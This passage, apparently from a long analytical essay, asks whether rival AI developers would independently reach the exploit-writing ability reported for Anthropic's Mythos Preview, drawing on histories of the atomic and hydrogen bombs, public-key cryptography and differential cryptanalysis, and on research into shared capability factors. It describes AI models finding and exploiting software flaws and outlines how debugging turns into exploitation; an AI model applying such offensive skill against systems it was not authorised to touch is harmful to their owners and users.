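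Deliberately training a model for a skill is more like the 2016 experiment. If hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic's researchers reported for Mythos Preview, Lenski's experiment may be the closer comparison. A rival's model might then be missing one step or many, and its test scores might be the same in either case. The comparison is limited because developers read each other's papers and can aim for a result they have seen someone else achieve.

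### The chips everyone uses

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that accidents of this kind have shaped AI research. An idea can win because it suits the chips and software available at the time, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems. By the late 1980s researchers had most of the basic methods. Several people had separately invented one of them, backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight in a network. But ordinary processors ran large networks too slowly.

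Neural networks took off only in the early 2010s, once researchers ran them on graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, to do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

Without the market for video games, some other approach to AI might have led for years, though it might have ended up with much the same capabilities. Hooker's argument is about which methods win, and nobody can rerun AI research from the 1980s to see whether the capabilities would differ.

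Rival developers are more likely to rediscover each other's capabilities once the whole field has settled on one method, even if the original choice of method was arbitrary. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks on chips that do the same sort of arithmetic, so they are likely to come across the same capabilities in roughly the same order. Their similar results are therefore weak evidence about what a developer with different hardware and a different method would find.

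### How finely to describe a capability

Many disputes about whether a technology was inevitable are really about how specifically to describe it. Arthur doubts that cars had to run on petrol, but he doesn't dispute that there would have been cars. Bostrom's conjecture is about basic capabilities, and it allows for differences in when and how they are reached.

Part of this is simple probability. A detailed result can never be more likely than a broader one that includes it, because anything that fits the detailed description also fits the broader one. Almost any technology will therefore look inevitable if someone describes it broadly enough, or like a fluke if they add enough detail.

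How inevitable Mythos Preview seems depends on how specific the description is. It was close to certain that some AI model would help people find software flaws, and earlier models already did. It was probably also very likely that some model would eventually write working exploits with little human help, but much less certain that one would do so by April 2026. Anthropic being first, and giving the model mainly to defenders, depended on the decisions of a small number of people.

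How much detail to include when describing a capability depends on the decision. A hospital under attack doesn't need to know how the attacker's model was built, so the description can leave that out. It must include the date the capability arrives, because defenders need time to make repairs, and the model's level of skill, because a model that needs an expert's help is a different threat from one that works alone.

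The order of arrival also matters. Bostrom accepts that the consequences of a set of technologies may depend on which comes first. They may also depend on which developer comes first. Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because no company that publishes its model weights had reached the same capability earlier.

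## Were nuclear weapons and secret cryptography rediscovered?

Nuclear weapons and the secret cryptography of the 1970s resemble a withheld AI model more closely than telephones or keyboards do, because their first developers tried to stop others from learning how they worked. Others still developed them between two and nineteen years later, though some had a lot of help.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, three years after it began the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. It needs plutonium or a rare form of uranium, and producing either takes a large industry. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) compares what each country knew when it began its bomb program, in a chapter first published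 as a 1995 article with Graham Spinardi.

In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a fairly detailed history of the Manhattan Project. It described how the Americans had made their plutonium and uranium, but left out the implosion design of the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of that design. Soviet physicists were already working on their own design, but decided that copying the American one was safer.

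The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The stolen papers and the Smyth Report did save them some searching by letting them concentrate on fewer approaches.

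Britain had even better information. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered as a working manual. They still took five years to build a bomb. They also had to change the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon. In 1944 Britain had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 its programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

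France's bomb is a better candidate for independent rediscovery. French physicists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but they helped produce the materials rather than design the weapon, and MacKenzie found no evidence that France copied an earlier bomb. China is a mixed case. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and handed over plans for a uranium plant, but broke a promise to supply a prototype bomb. When two Soviet weapons designers left in 1960, the Chinese recovered useful data from papers the designers had shredded.

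The Soviet Union took four years from the start of a serious programme to its first test, Britain and France took five each, and China took about nine. France had no blueprint and was as quick as Britain, so a blueprint evidently helped less than one might expect. The comparison is rough because the countries differed in money and urgency, and each had to produce its own plutonium or uranium. These dates therefore don't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

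Knowing that a bomb could be built probably mattered more to later programmes than knowing how it was designed. Before 1945, the German and Soviet governments did not believe a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 had a similar effect on poorer countries. The four years between the American and Soviet tests therefore show how long the Soviet Union took to match a success it knew about. If the United States had never built the bomb, another country could have taken much longer to build one.

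### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which supplies much of its power. American physicists spent years on a design that did not seem to work. In spring 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller came up with a two-stage design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The United States tested it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a similar design in November 1955.

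Before either country had tested a two-stage bomb, Americans were already arguing over how much the Soviets had borrowed from them. Fuchs had lost contact with the American programme in 1946. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe argued that anything Fuchs knew would be irrelevant or even misleading, because the successful design was so different from the early one. Teller replied that the two designs were not so different, and that Fuchs had himself worked on a scheme involving compression by radiation. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the dispute was also political, because if Teller was right, the physicists who had resisted his project might have lost the United States its lead.

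Bethe seems to have been closer to the truth. Wellerstein and Geist found no sign in the declassified Soviet papers that Soviet scientists had any insight into the American design. Even after finding their own two-stage design, the Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. In *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blamed an unidentified spy at Los Alamos. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians thought the book's case sketchy. Russia has not released all its records, so a spy is still possible.

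German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the material Fuchs passed on in 1948 did include a plan that used radiation for compression. The Soviet physicists thought a simpler arrangement would do, so they made Fuchs's plan a backup and never analysed it. They had an important part of the answer for six years without recognising it.

The Soviets started with a different design. In August 1953 they tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", a single-stage bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, but they couldn't make it much bigger at a reasonable cost. In January 1954 Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb in which an atomic explosion would compress something like a Sloika. They expected hot gas to compress it and had not yet realized that radiation could.

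On 1 March 1954, the United States set off a very large hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test code-named Bravo. Goncharov writes that the news convinced the Soviet team that an effective method existed. They had already given up on one of their designs and could see the limits of another, so only a two-stage design was left. They arrived at the idea of compression by radiation in March and April, three years after Teller and Ulam. This looks like a real rediscovery, but the team knew which of their own ideas to pursue because the American test had shown that an effective method existed. Without that knowledge, they might have taken much longer.

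British scientists had a closer view of the same tests because the United States let them watch the 1954 series and fly aircraft through the clouds to collect samples. Nuclear Weapon Archive says the debris would have given them clear evidence of strong compression, while FAS says only that it may have provided early clues. Britain's first attempt, in May 1957, was weaker than expected, although radiation compression produced most of its energy, according to RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*. A test that November succeeded.

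China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, three years after its first atomic bomb. France, a much richer country, tested one in 1968, eight years after its first atomic bomb. Wealth and scientific strength don't seem to be enough to predict when a country will find the idea behind the hydrogen bomb.

### Public-key cryptography

A nuclear test is hard to hide, so every later nuclear programme had proof that a bomb could work. Cryptographers, however, can hide that they have discovered anything, as the British intelligence agency GCHQ did for more than two decades.

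Two people who want to write to each other in code traditionally have to share a secret key first, and that key is hard to deliver safely. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on a key without sending it. In one version, they openly agree on a prime number, say 11, and a base, say 2. One secretly picks the power 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ after division by 11, which is 5. The other secretly picks the power 7 and sends the remainder of 2⁷, which is 7. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power. Both 7⁴ and 5⁷ leave a remainder of 3, so 3 is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen the 5 and the 7 but not the secret powers, which are very hard to recover when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

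James Ellis of GCHQ argued in January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method in a report dated 20 November 1973, according to Safari Books Online. In 1974 a third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the exchange described above.

Outside GCHQ, Ralph Merkle, then a student in California, devised a less practical scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the key exchange in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Cocks had found essentially the same method four years earlier, as The Aperiodical notes.

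The academics were therefore about six years behind on the general idea, four on RSA and two on the key exchange. They made the last two discoveries in the opposite order from GCHQ, which suggests that neither discovery depended on the other. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ did not disclose it until December 1997.

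The mathematics is essentially the same, so these are the same discovery in a strict sense, unlike many of the pairs on the older lists of multiples. The evidence for who came first is weaker, since GCHQ held all of it. A note on a reposted chapter by Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, mentions that the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the agency's claims. But Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education.

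Even GCHQ's work had an outside source. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), Ellis said he got the idea from a wartime proposal by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories. The researcher had suggested that the recipient, rather than the sender, could hide a message by adding noise to the line, which would drown it out for anyone listening in.

### A secret that lasted about fifteen years

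IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. It scrambles a message over 16 rounds, mixing in parts of a secret key each time. IBM published the whole procedure but did not explain why it chose the tables that do much of the scrambling. Many people suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

The secrecy concealed a strength in the cipher, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), by Don Coppersmith, one of the designers. By 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the team kept quiet because an explanation would have revealed the technique and weakened the American lead in cryptography. The NSA apparently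 knew about the technique already, in which case IBM's discovery was itself a rediscovery.

The attack compares two messages that differ in a known way. Each round combines message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If two pieces of message, m₁ and m₂, meet the same piece of key k, then

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

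The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. A table's 16 possible output differences are not equally likely. In one of Coppersmith's examples, only 8 can occur, and one of those comes up for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker can therefore guess a likely pattern of differences through all the rounds, look for pairs of messages that fit it, and work back to parts of the key.

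IBM's rule was that no output difference could occur for more than 8 of 32 pairs. Even with a one-in-four chance at a single table, the pattern has to survive many tables over many rounds, so its probability shrinks roughly exponentially. Breaking the full cipher this way takes about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

Bert den Boer published some of the same ideas in 1988, in an attack on a Japanese cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Sean Murphy published the method the same year. The open researchers had some clues, since the tables were public and people had worked out several of IBM's design rules from them, but there is no sign that anyone told them about the attack.

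The open field was 14 to 16 years behind on differential cryptanalysis but only two to six years behind on public-key cryptography, even though neither required more than pen, paper and a modest computer. The difference probably has more to do with how many people were looking than with how hard the discoveries were. Anyone who thought seriously about computer networks in the 1970s was likely to run into the problem of sharing keys. Far fewer outsiders were trying to break modern ciphers, and once more of them did, several reached the same method within about two years. A secret can last a long time if nobody else is working on the problem, but many people are working on hacking and AI.

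### What the blueprints left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the slow progress of the later nuclear programmes to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people can't fully put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would let someone else do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons depend on such skills, the world could "uninvent" them. After perhaps two generations without design or production, the skills would be lost even though the documents survived, and anyone who wanted a bomb would largely have to reinvent it.

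Part of their evidence is Los Alamos, which was originally planned for 43 people, including five secretaries, because the physicists thought designing the bomb would be simple once they had the plutonium. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on engineering problems nobody had expected.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but did not trust them without experienced judgement. One said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. New designers took about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the country had only about fifty good ones. Some interviewees had a reason to stress judgement, since it helped their case against a ban on nuclear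 testing, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment it wanted and thoroughly searched the published literature, but it still had no bomb after some fifteen years, when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. It was short of skilled people, and an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

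A good objection to all this is that in every country known to have tested a nuclear weapon by the mid-1990s, the first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the critical skills passed only from person to person. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, also failed in its first two tests in 1953, one of which left the test tower standing, even though it had access to Los Alamos's files. Livermore was deliberately trying something new, however, so its failures are weak evidence about copying.

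MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people would still know that a bomb is possible, and could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional explosives. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accept that people who took short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. There is quite strong evidence that the need for tacit knowledge slows weapons programs, but this need has not stopped any state that kept trying and that nobody stopped by force.

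A smaller group may never get that far. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, decades after several governments had succeeded. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, and the anthrax it released in Tokyo was a vaccine strain that is practically harmless to people. The cult did make a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. One badly run cult is thin evidence, but its failure with biological weapons suggests that money and published research may not be enough to repeat what a government laboratory has done.

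### Weapons that states gave up

Some countries could probably have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. Sweden seriously researched a bomb before abandoning the idea in the 1960s. South Africa went further and built a small arsenal, then dismantled it. These decisions count against the view that a capability spreads to everyone who can reach it. They don't show that restraint prevents a capability from being developed at all, because other countries already had the bomb.

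The record is worse where a leading country gave something up and hoped that others would too. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly ran an enormous programme. Something similar happened by accident with the hydrogen bomb. In 1946 Teller proposed a layered bomb much like the Soviet Sloika, and the Americans passed it over because they couldn't scale it up enough. The Soviets built theirs, and what they learned helped them reach the two-stage design.

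### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The table shows how long after the first party each later one succeeded, measured from test to test for the bombs and from discovery to rediscovery for the cryptography.

| Case | Interval in years | Independence of the later work | Scarce materials or tacit skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | 4 | Low, with a stolen design | Both |
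| Atomic bomb, Britain | 7 | Low, with staff from Los Alamos | Both |
| Atomic bomb, France | 15 | Fairly high, after an existence proof | Both |
| Atomic bomb, China | 19 | Mixed, with Soviet training and plant designs | Both |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | 3 | Probably high, after an existence proof | Both, but less tacit skill than for the atomic bomb |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, Britain | 5 | Disputed, with samples from American tests | As above |
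| Hydrogen bomb, China and France | 15 and 16 | Uncertain, after an existence proof | As above |
| Public-key cryptography | 2 to 6 | High, with no existence proof | Neither |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 | High, with at most indirect clues | No scarce materials, some skill |

Building a leading AI model is more like building a bomb than discovering a theorem. It takes very large numbers of expensive chips, and staff who have learned from failed experiments that nobody published. These requirements keep out most newcomers but do much less to hold back the leading companies, which already have both and are in roughly the position of a country with its own supply of plutonium.

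AI developers also tend to announce what their models can do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within weeks of having it, so its rivals, like the Soviet physicists after Bravo and unlike Diffie and Hellman, knew that someone had already succeeded. To get the longer delays seen in cryptography, a developer would have to keep the capability itself secret, which would make it hard to warn the people who need to defend against it.

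The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that a finished AI model can be copied perfectly, along with whatever its makers learned by trial and error and built into its weights. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed design, and it still needed four years to build a bomb. Even American weapons laboratories couldn't be sure that two warheads made to the same specification were the same. Running a copy of a model still takes chips, though far fewer than training did. The need for tacit knowledge can slow down a developer that has to build its own model, but it offers almost no protection once the weights have been stolen or published.

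## Why would hacking skill appear in one general model after another?

A rival that can't steal or download a model's weights has to develop hacking skill through its own training. Whether it will do so without trying depends largely on why Mythos Preview was good at hacking. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. They said the same improvements that helped the model patch flaws also made it "substantially more effective at exploiting them".

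OpenAI had described the same pattern four months earlier. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which announced a new model in OpenAI's Codex line for programmers, reported that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". Scores on one of OpenAI's main security tests had jumped three times, each time with a new Codex model. The explanation is somewhat more credible because two competitors give it, but outsiders can't check either account, and a company may prefer to describe a dangerous skill as a by-product rather than a choice.

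Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made large gains in software engineering, reasoning, computer use and research, and judged its gains over its predecessors to be above the earlier trend. Gains across so many areas fit general improvement better than special training in hacking, though some security training could still have contributed.

### How debugging leads to hacking

Suppose an online shop's software calculates a bill by multiplying an item's price by the number ordered. The programmer assumed nobody would order fewer than one. A customer who enters minus three gets a negative bill, and the shop may end up paying them.

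Someone debugging this software would read the code to work out what it should do and what it assumes. They would guess which assumption might fail, run the program with an order that tests the guess, and check the bill. If the bill was right, they would revise the guess and try again. Someone looking for a security flaw would follow the same steps, but would care only about assumptions that an outsider can break and failures that do harm. If both found that the software accepts negative orders, the programmer would add a line to reject them, while the thief would place a negative order to exploit the flaw.

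Real flaws are much harder to find, but the routine is similar. Mythos Preview sometimes added code to a program to show what was happening inside it, or used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it.

OpenAI's announcement describes a discovery that came out of debugging. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, was using an earlier Codex model to study a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Asking the model outright didn't work, so he led it through the ordinary steps of setting up a test copy and feeding it malformed input. Its attempts to reproduce the known flaw revealed odd behaviour, which within a week led to previously unknown flaws. Most of the work was careful testing, though a human expert directed it.

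Using a flaw can take much more work than finding it. An attacker may need many steps to turn a fault in a web browser into control of the computer. A model doing this has to plan, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes, as it does in a long programming job. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of finishing. If an exploit takes 20 steps and the model has the same independent chance, p, of getting each one right, its chance of completing them all is p²⁰.

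| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Anthropic's results look a bit like this. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The arithmetic is too simple, since a model can retry a failed step, and one missing piece of knowledge can block every attempt. Still, it shows how a skill could seem to appear suddenly even though the abilities behind it improved gradually. So a score near zero is poor evidence that a rival is far behind.

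The same results count against the simplest version of the general explanation, in which being good with code is enough to make a model good at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 was already a strong programmer, yet Anthropic had written a month earlier that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

It also helps that guesses about software are often quick to check. Automatic tools can separate real faults in how a program handles memory from false alarms. Anthropic's team sent Firefox 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. A model can therefore test its own guesses as it works, and a developer can reward correct ones during training without paying an expert to judge each answer. Other dangerous skills may not appear in one model after another in this way. In a biology laboratory, for example, an experiment can take weeks and fail for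 reasons nobody can identify.

### A common factor in test scores

If hacking skill comes from general ability, models that do well on one kind of test should tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not a large number of abilities. A model could be good at fifty tasks only because its developer worked on each one.

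The usual way to look for such correlations is principal component analysis. It combines scores on many tests into one weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the remaining variation. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to 77 models from 21 families, which are sets of models of different sizes built in much the same way. Their tests ranged from general knowledge and common sense to mathematics and programming. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised programming.

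Within a family, a model's position on these components rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the model's position, C is the amount of computing, and θ and ν vary from family to family. In this picture, developers differ mainly in how much computing they need to reach a given level. Ruan and colleagues also used only weaker models and ordinary test scores to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a model to act by itself. Programming ability mattered most. Hacking is such a task, so the result fits the general explanation, although the team did not test hacking.

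Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied tests and found a weaker common factor, which captures about half the variation in scores. Epoch AI has also compared how pairs of tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A coding test and a mathematics test therefore tend to rank models almost as similarly as two tests of the same kind.

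Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Likewise, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. For rediscovery, it would be more useful to know whether different tests give similar rankings of models released within a few months of each other. The tests may well agree less on those models.

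The number of factors also depends on which tests a study includes. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found a single general factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. This work has barely covered hacking. Epoch AI's general collection contains almost no security tests, so its common factor shows that many other abilities rise together. Inferring that hacking rises with them is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one because so much of hacking is programming.

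A more direct method is to score hacking separately and compare it with general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical approach behind Epoch AI's index, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. The version in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses the formula

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model two units better should score 88 per cent.

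For hacking, Epoch AI adds 34 security tests and estimates each model's capability from security results alone. A model whose cyber score is higher than its general score is better at hacking than expected from its general ability. Comparing the scores can show that one model or one company's models stand out, but not whether hacking is improving faster than everything else, because the method scales both scores to rise at the same overall pace.

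### Models with different designs

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes each fragment of text by weighing the fragments around it. Whether models of different designs also end up alike matters for convergence.

One way to tell how similar models are is to compare their mistakes, since two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random picks. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but more accurate models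 also did so even after the team allowed for both factors.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and on those questions the best models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The architectures that Kim and colleagues compared, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are all transformers. Their results are good evidence that transformers from different companies grow more alike as they improve, but they don't show whether other kinds of network would too.

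State-space models, one alternative to transformers, carry forward a running summary of the text. The debugging argument suggests that such a model would also become good at hacking once it was good enough at code and long tasks, because the argument depends on the work a model does rather than on its architecture. But this is only an argument, and data from transformers can't confirm that it holds for other architectures.

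A more ambitious line of research looks inside the models. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar inputs similar lists. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or whether they take text or images. If that is right, models would grow alike because they are learning about the same world, and a developer with an unusual design could still arrive at similar representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming".

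Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, and on several common measures longer lists look more similar by chance. Larger models also tend to have more layers, or stages of processing. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives two 48-layer models 2,304 chances of a lucky match, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

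To correct for this, the team shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, measured how similar the models still looked, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Models still agreed about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how close those neighbours were. For example, two models might place a photograph of a cat nearest to the same few other photographs, but at different distances. Chance is a much smaller problem when measuring shared neighbours, because unrelated models would share only 1 per cent of their 10 nearest neighbours out of 1,001 inputs, whatever the models' size.

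*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply from October, shows that the correction for choosing the best-matching layers could itself have removed the trend, so the larger claim is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is closer to the question of skills. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their internal representations were most similar in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.86 on a common similarity measure, compared with 0.61 for trained ones. The untrained models' high score suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared design. Two models may represent a piece of code in much the same way and still differ in what they can do with it, so research on representations adds little to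 the case for convergence in hacking, and test results are better evidence.

### Causes that developers share

Two developers are more likely to get the same result if the results have a shared cause. If each has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a capability and the chances are independent, both will reach it 25 per cent of the time. If a single shared cause determines both outcomes, both will reach it 50 per cent of the time, and the second success adds no information beyond the first. The leading AI companies fall between these two cases, probably much closer to the second.

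General models from different developers train on much of the same text. Anthropic's web crawler, for example, collects pages from public sites and skips pages that need a password, so any rival can collect the same material. Public discussions of software flaws are therefore available to every developer. Developers also build on the same published research, including the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017 and the rest of the industry then adopted.

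AI developers get much of their hardware from the same supplier, Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company designed GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its February 2026 coding model, together with the Nvidia machines used to train and run it. Nvidia also supplies many of OpenAI's competitors.

They also aim at the same tests. OpenAI's announcement of that model and Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview both feature SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model fixes problems in existing software, and Terminal-Bench, in which it carries out tasks by typing commands. Both companies want high scores, so they push their models to get better at repairing unfamiliar code and working from a command line, which are also a large part of hacking.

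Companies want to buy programming help, so every large developer has a reason to improve its models' coding. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI as running into the dangers of its coding model while racing to build the most powerful one.

Customer demand could even explain the common factor in test scores. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Both have precedents. Early language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, whereas the program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else.

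A rival would probably catch up whether hacking skill comes with general ability or depends on what developers train for, as long as customers kept paying for the same things. But if it depends on training, a model that learned to code would also learn to hack only if the two required enough of the same skills, and a company that cared about neither could build a strong model without them.

Because AI developers share data, customers and chips, it is hard to tell what an industry built differently would produce. But this overlap strengthens the case that one company's restraint would not stop the others. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, its rivals would still have had the same web pages, Nvidia chips and customers. They would have lost only what they get from Anthropic, such as its published methods, its models' outputs and the knowledge that it had succeeded.

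### How much a developer's emphasis matters

After Epoch AI removed the general component, one other component stood out slightly from the noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

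Comparing OpenAI's GPT‑5.2‑Codex and GPT‑5.3‑Codex comes closer to testing the effect of direct training on security work. OpenAI described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as the first model it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If direct training matters a lot, GPT‑5.3‑Codex should have been much better at hacking than GPT‑5.2‑Codex.

The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at hacking than its predecessor is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model only matched its predecessor on a set of professional hacking challenges, and scored 90 per cent against 87 on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications. The launch announcement gives a larger gain on hacking challenges, from 67.4 to 77.6 per cent. The two documents may count attempts differently, since the system card's figures reflect whether a model succeeds at least once in a dozen tries.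 Even the larger gain, about 10 points, is smaller than the model's 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench, which is not a security test.

A general improvement could therefore explain most of what these scores show. GPT‑5.2, the general model from the same generation, also scored 67.7 per cent on the hacking challenges without the extra coding work that went into GPT‑5.2‑Codex. But GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's thresholds for high cyber capability, including one for attacks on simulated networks. Direct training may have made it more consistent without raising its best performance by much. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't settle how much direct training contributed.

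Two versions of Mythos Preview provide better evidence that the later stages of training matter. Epoch AI reports that an early internal version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The improvement came during training, but it may have come from more general practice rather than extra security work. The same uncertainty applies to GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with GLM-5.2, because the post-training that set it apart can also improve general coding.

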